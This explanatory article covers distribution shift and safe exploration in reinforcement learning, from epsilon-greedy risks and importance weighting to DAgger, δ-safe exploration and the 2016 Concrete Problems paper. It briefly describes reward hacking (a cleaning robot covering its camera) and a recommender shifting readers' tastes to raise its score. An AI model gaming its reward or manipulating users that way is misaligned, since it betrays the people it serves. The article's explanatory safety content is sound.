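# Distribution shift and safe exploration in learned agents

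## How agents learn by trial, and why the training world matters

Distribution shift and safe exploration are two problems that arise when a machine learns from experience how to act. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system trained on and the situations it meets in use. It can cause behaviour that worked well in training to fail or do damage. Safe exploration is the problem of letting a system try unfamiliar actions, as it must to learn, without causing harm that outweighs what it learns. Statisticians and roboticists had studied both for years before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed them among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. The two problems conflict, and explaining how requires some vocabulary.

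### Agent, environment and policy

In a robot that cleans an office, the control program is the agent, a system that observes an environment and repeatedly chooses actions in it. The environment is everything else. By convention, that includes the robot's own wheels, brushes and battery, because the program cannot change them at will. At each step, the environment is in some state. For example, the robot might be in the kitchen doorway with its battery at 40 percent and a coffee spill two metres ahead. The program picks an action, such as driving forward, mopping or returning to the charger. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that scores the step. A designer might set +1 for each spill removed and −3 for a flat battery, since someone then has to carry the robot back to its charger.

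The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by letting the agent act and strengthening whatever behaviour earns reward.

Mathematicians write this set-up as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states, actions and rewards, together with a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to the new state s′ and the reward r. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the designer has to include in the state any history that affects them. If a mopped floor stays slippery for ten minutes, for example, the state has to include the time since the last mopping. The agent aims to get the largest expected return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones usually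 count for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. The robot starts out without knowing p. Often it cannot see the whole state either, since a camera at ankle height cannot see behind a desk, and the process is then called partially observable.

The same terms apply to a language-model agent, a large language model that acts through tools such as a command line or a browser. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes one as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the model is the policy, text or images are the observations, and tool calls and pieces of code are the actions.

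### Exploration and exploitation

A program that learns from labelled examples is given the right answer for each one. A robot that learns from reward finds out how well the action it took turned out, but nothing about the actions it passed over. If it once gets decent results on crumbs with its brush and sticks to the brush from then on, it will never find out that suction is faster. Exploitation means taking the action that looks best on current knowledge, and exploration means taking some other action to learn what it does. Pure exploitation does badly even in very simple settings. In a standard test with 2,000 random problems of ten options each, a learner that always takes the option with the best record so far finds the best one in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first sample of the best option is unlucky, and it never goes back to that option.

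The simplest remedy is the epsilon-greedy rule. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action it currently rates highest, and with probability ε it picks one of all its actions at random. The rule is crude because the agent keeps choosing at random even after it has identified the best action. With ten actions and ε = 0.1, it then takes the best one only 91 percent of the time (0.9 plus a tenth of 0.1). But the agent also keeps trying every action, which the convergence proofs for the best-known reinforcement learning algorithms require.

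### A robot at the top of the stairs

Suppose the robot reaches the top of a staircase, where it can move forward, back, left or right, and moving forward sends it down the stairs and destroys it. Suppose also that it already rates one of the other three actions highest, so it moves forward only by chance. With ε = 0.1, it acts at random on one step in ten, and a quarter of those random actions are forward, so each step at the edge carries a 2.5 percent chance of a fall. The cumulative chance passes one half at the 28th such step and reaches 1 − 0.975^100, or about 92 percent, after 100.

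Lowering ε only delays a fall. At ε = 0.01, the robot needs about 1,000 steps at the edge to reach the same 92 percent chance of falling. A common refinement is to shrink ε as learning proceeds, for instance to 1/t at step t. The chance of a fall is then 1/4 on the first step, 1/8 on the second and 1/12 on the third. Because the sum of these chances grows without limit, a robot that kept returning to the edge would still eventually fall with probability 1. Shrinking ε faster could avoid this, but the robot would no longer be guaranteed to keep trying every action indefinitely.

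An agent's mistakes during training matter little in a video game. A standard teaching example is a grid with a cliff along one side, where an agent that steps over the edge loses 100 points and returns to the start. An algorithm called Q-learning estimates what each action would be worth if the agent acted perfectly afterwards. Trained under the epsilon-greedy rule, it settles on the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and its random moves keep sending it over. A related algorithm called Sarsa includes the random moves in its estimates, so it learns a longer path away from the edge and earns more during training. Both algorithms learn about the cliff by going over it, but this does no lasting harm because the agent is reset each time.

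Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, noted that most exploration methods with proven guarantees assume the environment is ergodic, which here means that the agent can get from any state to any other by some suitable policy. Informally, as they put it, any mistake can eventually be forgiven. But most physical systems would break before they had explored much, and a crashed robot helicopter cannot put itself back in the air. A state from which the agent cannot get back to where it was, whatever it does next, is an irreversible state, or trap. An agent can be trapped without being wrecked, and Moldovan and Abbeel also mention the skier who avoids going down into a valley that has no lift.

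A designer who looks only at averages can also miss this sort of ruin. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one for each time step on the way. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, with a 1 percent chance on each trip that somebody destroys the robot. The detour takes 20 steps and is safe. The direct route has the higher expected score per trip, about 89 points against 80, but only if the robot starts every trip intact. Over repeated trips, the detour has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip onwards, and a robot on the direct route has about a 5 percent chance of surviving 300 trips.

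A designer of the delivery robot who looked far enough ahead would still get the right answer from expected totals. In a coin game from the same paper, expected totals mislead however far ahead the designer looks. A player starts with 100 points and stakes everything each round on a fair coin, gaining 50 percent on heads and losing 40 percent on tails. Average wealth grows by 5 percent a round. After two rounds the equally likely outcomes are 225, 90, 90 and 36, so the average has risen to about 110 while three players in four have lost money. In the long run nearly everyone's wealth falls toward zero. Baumann and colleagues report that a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, free to choose how much to stake, also ended with less than it began with. Such rewards are non-ergodic in a second, related sense, which is that the average over many copies of an agent differs from what one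 agent experiences over a long life. Someone who owns a single robot should care about the latter.

### Four ways the world can differ

The robot learns only from the situations it has been through. Let p₀ be the distribution of situations in training, meaning which ones occur and how often, and let p* be the distribution in deployment, when the robot is at work. Distribution shift is any difference between p₀ and p*, and it can have several quite different causes.

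The inputs may change while the right response to each stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, a robot trained in daylight on grey carpet may be put to work at night on dark wood. It should still mop up a coffee spill, but the spill no longer looks like the ones in training. The distribution of inputs P(x) has changed, but the relation P(y | x) between an input x and its correct answer y has not. One classical remedy, reweighting the training data, depends on the assumption that this relation stays the same.

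In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. Sheets of paper on the floor were rubbish in the training office, but in an architect's studio they may be drawings that somebody has laid out to compare. The camera image can be identical in both places, yet the correct action is the opposite. Better vision doesn't help, because the image doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

The way the environment responds to an agent's actions can also change, a problem that a system that only labels pictures never faces. On a freshly waxed floor, the robot brakes as usual but slides half a metre further. In the Markov decision process, the same state s and action a now give different probabilities for the next state s′.

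Finally, the agent's own behaviour may cause the change. If the robot reliably picks up whatever lies on the floor, people may stop using the bins, and after some months it works in an office with far more litter than any it trained in. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, named this auto-induced distributional shift. They contrast a crash-prediction system that trained on summer data and then encounters snowy roads, which it did not cause, with a news recommender whose choices change its readers' tastes or drive some readers away. The worry is that a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making its audience more predictable. In a simulated news feed, Krueger and colleagues added an outer training loop that repeatedly copied the best-scoring recommenders, and readers' interests drifted earlier,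 faster and further than without it. Because they had built the possibility of drift into the simulation, the experiment tests what the training method does when drift is possible but does not measure how common that is.

Researchers disagree about whether change caused by the agent itself should count as shift. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides one step of an agent's operation into five parts: the starting state, how sensors turn that state into an observation, how hardware turns the policy into an action, how the environment responds, and the reward. A shift occurs only when the mechanism behind at least one of these parts changes. For example, obstacles that move one square per step under a fixed rule do not create a shift unless the rule changes. Data that change only because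 the policy is still learning do not qualify either. Whether a change caused by the agent counts can therefore depend on what the state includes. If it includes the habits of the office staff, the robot has only moved its environment from one state to another under the same rules, but if those habits are part of the background, the rules have changed. The broader usage, which counts any gap between training and use, is more helpful for safety because the policy is equally unprepared in both cases.

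The finer division is useful instead for judging claims of robustness, since a robot that copes with new lighting may still fail on a waxed floor. Across published benchmarks and their own grid-world experiments, Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of methods varied with the part that changed, and that no method was best throughout. None of the studies they selected for mapping had tested a change in the sensors or in the hardware that runs the policy.

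They also give an example of a shift that leaves no trace in what the agent sees at the start. Before the shift, the agent starts on the left side of a room 70 percent of the time, and its camera shows the true side. Afterwards, it starts on the left 30 percent of the time, and the camera image is mirrored. The camera shows "left" in 70 percent of starts both before and after, so checking how often each image appears would find nothing wrong. The fault can become visible once the agent moves and the image moves in the wrong direction.

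### Where the two problems meet

Exploring is risky because the agent deliberately enters unfamiliar situations, where its past experience is a poor guide. But an agent that doesn't explore has gaps in its experience, which do no harm until it encounters a situation in deployment that it never learned to handle.

*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) shows the gap in a five-by-five grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner and earns a reward for reaching the next corner along the same side. In the test, only the starting corner changes. One learner used the epsilon-greedy rule, and the other used upper confidence bound (UCB), which picks the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) + c√(log t / N(s, a)). Here Q is the estimated worth of the action, t is the number of steps so far, c is a constant,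 and N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state, so rarely tried actions get a larger bonus. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, both learners quickly reached the best possible return from the training start. From the new start, UCB reliably found the best route, while the epsilon-greedy learner did worse and its results varied widely between runs. Both stored their estimates in a table with one entry per square and action, so the difference cannot come from how a neural network extrapolates. The epsilon-greedy learner had left much of the grid unexplored because the training task didn't require it.

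Larger systems show a similar pattern. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compares robot policies that learned from demonstrations alone with policies that also learned by trial and error. When something went wrong partway through a task, the demonstration-trained policy carried on despite the error, probably because the demonstrations contained no such cases. In one test, it kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding. The policy with trial-and-error experience had learned to recover from failed grasps, and its training had covered a wider workspace and more gripper angles. This broader coverage is a likely explanation for the difference, but the study doesn't isolate it because the two training methods also differ in other ways. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, argue that exploring more in training can help even in states the agent could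 not have reached during training. Their method widens the range of states from which the agent begins to learn.

Nothing in the five-by-five grid could hurt the learner; if it walked into a wall, it stayed where it was. At the top of the stairs, the UCB rule does worse than the epsilon-greedy rule because it explores more thoroughly. An action the robot has never tried there has N = 0, which makes its bonus unlimited, so UCB tries every action once before repeating any. The robot therefore goes over the edge by its fourth visit at the latest, whereas under epsilon-greedy it had an even chance of lasting 27 steps. A fence across the stairs would protect the robot during training, but it would also leave the robot with no experience of edges when it first enters a building without fences.

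## Before 2016: answers from statistics and robotics

A robot trained only in a fenced area without stairs has no data about stairs, and no calculation can make up for that. Statisticians began with an easier problem, in which the training data include every kind of situation the robot will meet, but in the wrong proportions.

### Reweighting the training data

Suppose engineers test the robot's spill detector on images of the office, 90 percent taken by day and 10 percent by night. The detector gets 2 percent of the day images and 20 percent of the night images wrong, for an overall error of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 percent. The customer then runs the robot half by day and half by night. The overall error rises to 11 percent because more of the images are taken at night, even though the error rates for day and night images haven't changed.

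Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, gave what became the standard correction for covariate shift. Each training example x gets an importance weight

w(x) = p*(x) / p₀(x),

which is how often x occurs in deployment divided by how often it occurs in training. Here a day image gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a night image gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted error is 0.9 × 0.56 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 × 20 = 11 percent, which is correct. The engineers need no labelled images from the customer's office for this. They do need the two frequencies, which they usually have to estimate, and they have to assume that the right answer for each image is the same in both places.

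The same weights can be used in training, where the learner minimises the weighted sum of its errors. The weights make a lasting difference only if the model is too simple to fit the true relation everywhere. Such a model can reduce its errors by day only by accepting larger errors at night, or the reverse, and the weights determine the balance. A model that can represent the true relation will converge on it with or without weights, given enough data of both kinds.

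The drawback of weighting is that a few examples can dominate the result. A common rule of thumb puts the effective sample size, meaning the number of deployment images that would give an equally precise estimate, at N/(1 + Var W), where N is the number of weighted examples and Var W is the variance of their weights. In the example the variance is about 1.78, so the effective sample size is about 36 percent of N. If night images make up only 0.1 percent of the training data, each has a weight of 500, and 10,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 40. Only about ten of the 10,000 show the office at night, and an error on one of them moves the estimate by five percentage points.

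Even these figures can overstate how informative the data is. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, examined the rule's derivation and found that it ignores the quantity being estimated. For the detector's error rate, the large-sample figure is closer to 23 percent than 36, because the errors are concentrated among the scarce night images. The rule also fails when the training set has no night images. Every weight is then equal, so the usual estimate equals the full sample size, even though nobody has tested the detector in half of the conditions it will work in.

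### A bound on error in a new place

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dropped the assumption that the right answers stay the same. They asked how badly a classifier h that sorts inputs into two classes can do in deployment, given its error in training. With probability at least 1 − η over the choice of samples, every classifier in the class under consideration satisfies

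ε*(h) ≤ ε₀(h) + ½D + 4√[(2v log 2m + log(2/η)) / m] + λ.

The left side is the error in deployment, and ε₀(h) is the error on the training distribution. D is an estimate of how differently the classifiers in the class can behave in training and deployment. It is twice the largest gap between how often any two of them disagree in training and how often the same two disagree in deployment. If two spill detectors agree on nearly every day image but on only half of the night images, day data is not enough to determine which of them is right at night. Engineers can estimate this kind of divergence from unlabelled images by training another classifier to distinguish training images from deployment images. The better that classifier performs, the larger the divergence.

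The square root term allows for error in estimating D from only m unlabelled images from each place. It grows with v, the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With 100,000 images from each place, η = 0.05 and a VC dimension of 10, the term is already about 0.2. With a VC dimension of 1,000 it is about 2. The bound then rules nothing out, because no error rate exceeds 1, but it is still useful for showing which quantities matter.

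The remaining term, λ, is the lowest sum of training error and deployment error that any single classifier in the class can achieve. It appears in the bound because the proof compares h with the classifier that achieves this minimum. In deployment, h's error rate is at most that classifier's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree, and their rate of disagreement changes by at most ½D between training and deployment. Computing λ requires labels from deployment because λ includes the deployment error rate.

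Suppose the images from the training office and the architect's studio look the same, and 10 percent of them in each place show paper on the floor, which is rubbish in the office but a drawing in the studio. A detector that was perfect in training has ε₀ = 0, and D is zero apart from sampling noise. Yet no classifier can label the paper correctly in both places, so λ and the detector's error in the studio are both 10 percent. In a second office where paper is still rubbish, every measurable term would be the same but the error would be zero, so unlabelled data cannot distinguish the two cases. Ben-David and colleagues also analysed adding a few labelled deployment examples to the training data, and found that the divergence and λ terms matter less as those examples get more weight.

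### Copying a driver

Both results assume the deployment distribution is fixed before the classifier is used. An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so this assumption does not hold for agents.

This difficulty arose early on, with ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 simulated pictures of roads, each paired with the correct turn, and it then drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. The simulated roads introduced another distribution shift when they curved less than the real one, and the network then did badly on sharp bends, as Pomerleau reported in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*.

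Pomerleau therefore switched to training the network on a person's driving. But a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the camera never records the view from near the edge or the steering that leads back. Once the network drives for itself, a small error takes the van off the person's line. The slightly unfamiliar view there makes another error more likely, and the van can drift further. Pomerleau's remedy was to shift each camera image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and to correct the steering direction to match. With these extra images, the network learned from about five minutes of human driving and drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. The images prepared it for sideways displacement, which Pomerleau had foreseen, but not for mistakes that nobody had thought of.

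Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded the number of mistakes such drift can cause. Suppose a copied policy makes a mistake with probability ε in each situation the expert would encounter, and a task takes T steps. If the policy always stayed in those situations, it would make Tε mistakes on average, which is one when T = 100 and ε = 0.01. But a mistake at step t can put the agent somewhere the expert never went, where it may get all the remaining T − t steps wrong. Summed over the whole task, these losses can grow with T², and the general bound is T²ε.

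At these values T²ε is 100, the total number of steps in the task, so the bound is no use as a forecast. Simple cases give a better idea of how many mistakes to expect. If the van leaves the road with probability 0.01 at each step and never gets back, the expected number of bad steps is about 37. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a milder case, in which a program predicts a sequence using each output as the input for the next. A second slip can cancel the first, but the expected number of mistakes is still about 29.

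### Letting the learner drive

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's answer was an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. The new policy performs the task, sometimes with the expert taking a share of the steps.
3. The expert labels every situation that came up with the action it would have taken there.
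4. These examples join all the earlier ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.

After repeating steps 2 to 4 for several rounds, the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation. By then, the training data include the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to and the actions the expert would take to recover.

Some policy in the sequence is guaranteed to have an expected cost of at most the expert's cost plus uTε, plus a constant. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the whole run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct a mistake at once, u is about 1, and the extra cost for T = 100 and ε = 0.01 is about one mistake. If recovery takes five steps, the extra cost is about five mistakes. At the top of the stairs, no expert can help after the wrong move, so u is close to T and the bound on the extra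 cost is again about T²ε.

The number of rounds must also grow roughly in proportion to uT, and the learning method's average loss must approach that of the best fixed policy. In addition, ε now means the error of the best available policy on all the situations that the successive learners got into, which may be harder to keep at 0.01 than the error on an expert's tidy runs.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space. A policy trained only to copy a human player did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart had stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, the policy trained only to copy the expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the training data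 showed none up close. Policies trained with DAgger eventually learned to get free.

DAgger corrects for distribution shift by letting a half-trained policy make its own mistakes, which an expert then corrects. In the racing game, a kart that fell was put back in the middle of the track, but on a mountain road the first rounds of training could destroy the vehicle. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) also notes that constant switching between policy and expert makes a robot oscillate, and that people struggle to give good corrections. The variant HG-DAgger lets the expert decide when to take over.

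Later work has reduced DAgger's theoretical advantage over plain copying. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that being able to query the expert gives no better guarantee in the worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain copying can also achieve linear growth in T. Their result requires an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, one policy for all time steps, a policy class that contains the expert, and training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises giving a low probability to the expert's action. They bound the chance that a whole run departs from the expert's, rather than adding up a risk for each step. A run that departs can lose at most T, and the chance of departure does not grow with T.

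Steering is harder, because a copied angle is never exactly the expert's angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves, if the copied policy is smooth and has no randomness beyond a fixed amount of noise. The demonstrations in their proof fit two different systems, and any such policy that imitates the expert well destabilises one of them. Policies that commit to several actions at a time did much better in their simulations, and demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations remove the problem. Pomerleau's shifted images were an early attempt to widen that range.

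These results explain why the case for DAgger now depends on the setting. DAgger has returned in the training of language-model agents, where one early error can spoil a long series of steps. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to repair software by learning from a larger one. At each turn, one of the two models was chosen at random to act, and the larger model was chosen less often as training went on. The larger model supplied the label at every turn. Student models of 4 and 8 billion parameters then solved 27.3 and 29.8 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software issues. These scores were 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points higher than those of the best rival training method. In a related scheme, *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) has the student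 begin a task and the expert finish it. Software repair suits DAgger as well as the racing game did, because a bad edit to a practice copy of the code does no damage.

### Keeping a way back

DAgger's guarantee is weakest where mistakes are final. Moldovan and Abbeel built their definition of safety on that case. The agent starts from a home state and has a belief, which is a probability for each environment it might be in. An exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy would bring the agent home with probability at least δ after an operator recalls it at a random moment. In symbols, if s₀ is home and S is the state at the moment of recall, there must be a return policy π such that

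E[Pr(reach s₀ from S under π)] ≥ δ.

The average covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its environment. A designer chooses δ, because requiring certainty would rule out almost any physical activity.

Moldovan and Abbeel defined safety for policies because a list of safe states and actions would not be enough. In one of their examples, two policies take the same first action from the same state, yet one is safe at δ = 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a trap. The definition also requires a single return policy that works across the agent's belief about its environment. Suppose a robot knows that one of two corridors leads home and the other is a dead end with no way out, but doesn't know which is which. Going to the place where the corridors start isn't safe, even though a way home exists.

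Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Moldovan and Abbeel proved this by reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula made of clauses with three terms each. They built a route home with one checkpoint for each clause and three gates at each checkpoint, one for each term. A gate opens only if its term is true, so the agent has some chance of getting home only if the formula can be satisfied. A general polynomial-time test for safety would therefore also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which no known algorithm does.

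Their approximation replaces the many possible environments with one average environment, which is misleading on its own. For example, if a rover believes there is a 50% chance that it can climb a certain slope, then in reality either all its attempts will succeed or all will fail. In the average environment, however, each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, so a rover that keeps trying will eventually reach the top. Moldovan and Abbeel corrected for this by subtracting a penalty based on how uncertain the result of each move is, and proved that the corrected estimate never exceeds the true chance of return.

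The program first finds the best return policy in the corrected environment, which gives a cautious estimate of the chance of getting home from every state. It then looks for the policy that explores most while keeping the average of those estimates, after again subtracting a penalty, at δ or above. This problem is a constrained Markov decision process, which later work on cost budgets also used, and standard methods solve it efficiently. The resulting policy is safe if the belief is right, but it can be overcautious. In small grid tests, the penalty was about twice as large as necessary.

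The main experiment simulated a rover on a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars, with heights from satellite data. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could enter craters that it couldn't leave. Moldovan and Abbeel measured exploration by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps. Ordinary exploration scored 3,214, because the rover soon got stuck in a crater. The score was 7,680 with δ = 0.98, 12,660 with δ = 0.90, and 35,975 with δ = 0.70. A rover that used the average environment without the penalty did as badly as the ordinary one, even with δ = 0.98.

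So the constraint increased exploration, which makes sense because a stranded rover learns little more. At the lower settings, however, the rover scored higher by taking more risk, and Moldovan and Abbeel give only one score for each setting. The rover also had two large advantages: a satellite map before it set out and the ability to measure heights from a distance. An agent with no such way to learn about a move before making it cannot tell a crater from a plain. And since the agent relies on its belief to judge whether a move is safe, a wrong belief, for example about slippery ground, would invalidate the guarantee. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) kept the requirement of a way back and reduced the computation needed by expanding outward from states known to be safe. This approach grew into its own line of research.

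### Two families of methods

In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) divided existing methods into those that change what the agent optimises and those that change how it explores.

An agent with a changed objective might maximise its worst possible return, subtract a penalty for risk, or maximise return subject to a constraint. The survey places Moldovan and Abbeel in the last group. The choice of objective can change which policy the agent picks. In an example from the survey, one policy earns 311 on average but has a worst outcome of 44, while another always earns 310. An agent that maximises the average picks the first policy, and one that guards against the worst case picks the second. Guarding against the worst case can make an agent too cautious. In tests on a cliff world with random outcomes, an algorithm of this kind was extremely pessimistic.

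Methods that change exploration mostly bring in outside knowledge. A designer can start the agent with what a teacher knows, derive a policy from demonstrations, or let the agent ask for advice while it learns. The winning entry in a 2009 competition to control a simulated helicopter began its search from neural networks that copied teachers who made no errors. Other exploration methods use a measure of risk to decide which actions to try.

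García and Fernández point out that the families overlap, because an agent with a new objective will also explore differently. But they offer protection at different times. An agent that starts with a cautious objective and no knowledge still has to find out which actions are dangerous, and it may do so by taking them. Outside knowledge can help from the first step, but only in the situations it covers. For example, an agent can't learn about the edge of the road from a driver who never leaves the middle.

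## 2016: the two problems as Amodei and colleagues stated them

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain led the work, with co-authors Dan Mané of Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley, and John Schulman of OpenAI. Amodei had come to the subject through speech recognition. His main example, in Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, was a system that learns from 10,000 hours of American speech, transcribes Americans perfectly and does terribly on a British or Indian accent. In an earlier interview, published in Conn (2016), *Transcript*, Amodei said he wrote the paper because research on such failures was scattered across largely unconnected fields, and because the better-known warnings about machines smarter than people concerned systems that nobody could yet test.

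Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and they sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. If the formal objective is wrong, even a perfect learner will do harm. A cleaning robot may knock over a vase because its reward depends only on the mess, which they called a negative side effect, or it may cover its camera so that it sees no mess, which they called reward hacking. The objective may instead be right but impractical to check often, a problem they called scalable oversight. For example, a robot can't ask its owner about every object on the floor.

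Safe exploration and distributional shift are both in the remaining group. In these problems, the objective is right and an agent with perfect beliefs would behave well, but harm comes from decisions based on too little data, badly chosen data or a model too simple for the task. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, summarised safe exploration more narrowly than the paper did, as avoiding irreversibly bad outcomes. A robot that scratches every door in the building while learning to steer would count as safe under that summary, but the damage could still outweigh the value of what it learns.

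### Exploration without regard to danger

When an epsilon-greedy robot explores at the top of the stairs, it is as likely to pick the fatal step as any other move. R-max, an algorithm with a proven guarantee of efficient learning, does worse. It treats every action as leading to the highest possible reward forever until the robot has tried that action often enough. If the highest reward is 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the untried step off the landing has an estimated value of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100. If ordinary cleaning earns 0.2 per step, continuing to clean has a value of only 20. From 50 steps away, the trip to the stairs has an estimated value of 0.99^50 × 100, or about 60, even if the robot earns nothing on the way, so it sets off. R-max therefore directs the robot to the stairs, whereas the UCB rule sent it over the edge after something else had brought it to the landing.

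Amodei and colleagues warned that more sophisticated methods might do even more harm. Some of these methods follow one exploratory plan for a whole episode, because random moves rarely get far. For example, if a staircase is ten squares down a corridor from the charger, an epsilon-greedy robot that currently prefers to stay near the charger is very unlikely to go straight there. With ε = 0.1, the chance that its next ten moves are all random steps toward the stairs is 0.025^10, or about 1 in 10^16. A robot that plans to explore the end of the corridor gets there in ten steps. Amodei and colleagues gave no experimental evidence for the warning, but their argument is hard to avoid, because a method that reaches more of the building also reaches more of the hazards.

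Yet an agent often needs very little knowledge to predict danger. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about them, and needs to know almost nothing about tigers to see that the book is safer. The epsilon-greedy rule does not use such knowledge, and most reinforcement learning agents in 2016 had none because their networks started from random weights.

In practice, engineers supplied the knowledge themselves. They could program a robot helicopter to override its learned policy and climb whenever it came too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. The dangers facing an agent that runs a power grid are much harder to list. An overload can depend on which lines are out of service at the same time, and a grid with 1,000 lines has 499,500 possible pairs, even without considering weather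 or demand. The dangers facing a search-and-rescue robot are also hard to list, so Amodei and colleagues wanted methods that don't depend on a complete list.

### Six routes to safer exploration

Amodei and colleagues considered safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems. They briefly outlined six directions that research had taken or might take, rather than reviewing the
work in full.

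**Risk-sensitive criteria** change what the agent maximises, as in the first of García and Fernández's two families. The agent might guard against the worst case, keep the probability of a very bad return small, or subtract a penalty for variance from the expected return. Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that nobody had tested these methods with deep neural networks, although some looked adaptable. A variance penalty can also lead the agent to choose a worse policy. Suppose one policy always gets a return of 10 and another gets 10 or 30 with equal probability. The second has a mean of 20 and a variance of 100, so an agent that subtracts a fifth of the variance scores it at 0 and picks the first, even though the second never does worse. In related work, the designer limits the risk of changing policies by estimating from recorded data how a new policy would perform, and adopting it only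 if it is very likely to be an improvement.

**Demonstrations** might remove the need to explore at all. The agent can copy an expert, as ALVINN did, or use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward that the expert seems to be pursuing. Amodei and colleagues expected that some further learning might still be necessary, so they proposed using the demonstrations as a baseline and limiting how far the agent explores away from it. But even a small departure can be disastrous, since on the landing a safe policy and a fatal one differ by a single step.

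**Simulated exploration** lets an agent make mistakes where they do no harm. Some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, since many real situations are too complex for a simulator to capture. But the agent could learn about danger in simulation and then explore more conservatively in the real world. Amodei and colleagues saw an open problem in systems that alternate between learning and deployment. Such a system has plenty of simulated experience, which misrepresents the consequences of its actions to some degree, and accurate real-world records, which come from older policies. It was unclear how to use both to update the policy safely.

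**Bounded exploration** lets the agent act freely inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable or does limited harm. For example, a hovering quadcopter that cuts its motors for two seconds falls 19.6 metres, ignoring air resistance. If its motors can lift twice its weight, it needs another 19.6 metres to stop. If this is its worst possible mistake, it can experiment freely above 40 metres. A designer with a model of the environment can predict whether an action will take the agent out of the region. Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement of a way home is one definition of such a region. Other definitions limit the probability of a huge loss, or require a separate safety function to stay within its constraint with high probability.

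**Trusted policy oversight** checks individual actions instead of fixing a safe region in advance. It needs a model of the environment and a backup policy, which is a cautious policy, trusted to be safe, that can take over when the learning policy is about to do something risky. The agent may take any action from which the backup policy could still recover. A quadcopter at 15 metres is outside the region where any action is allowed, but it may cut its motors for one second because it would lose only 9.8 metres of height, including the recovery. The calculation is only as good as the model. If a weak battery limits the motors' lift to 1.4 times the craft's weight, the same manoeuvre takes about 17 metres and the quadcopter would hit the ground.

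**Human oversight** means asking a person before doing anything that might be unsafe. An agent may explore too often or too fast for a person to keep up. If it acts ten times a second and refers one action in a hundred, somebody has to answer 360 questions an hour. The agent therefore needs to judge for itself which actions are risky, and it needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer. This is easier for a quadcopter, which can hover, than for a car on a motorway, which can't safely stop.

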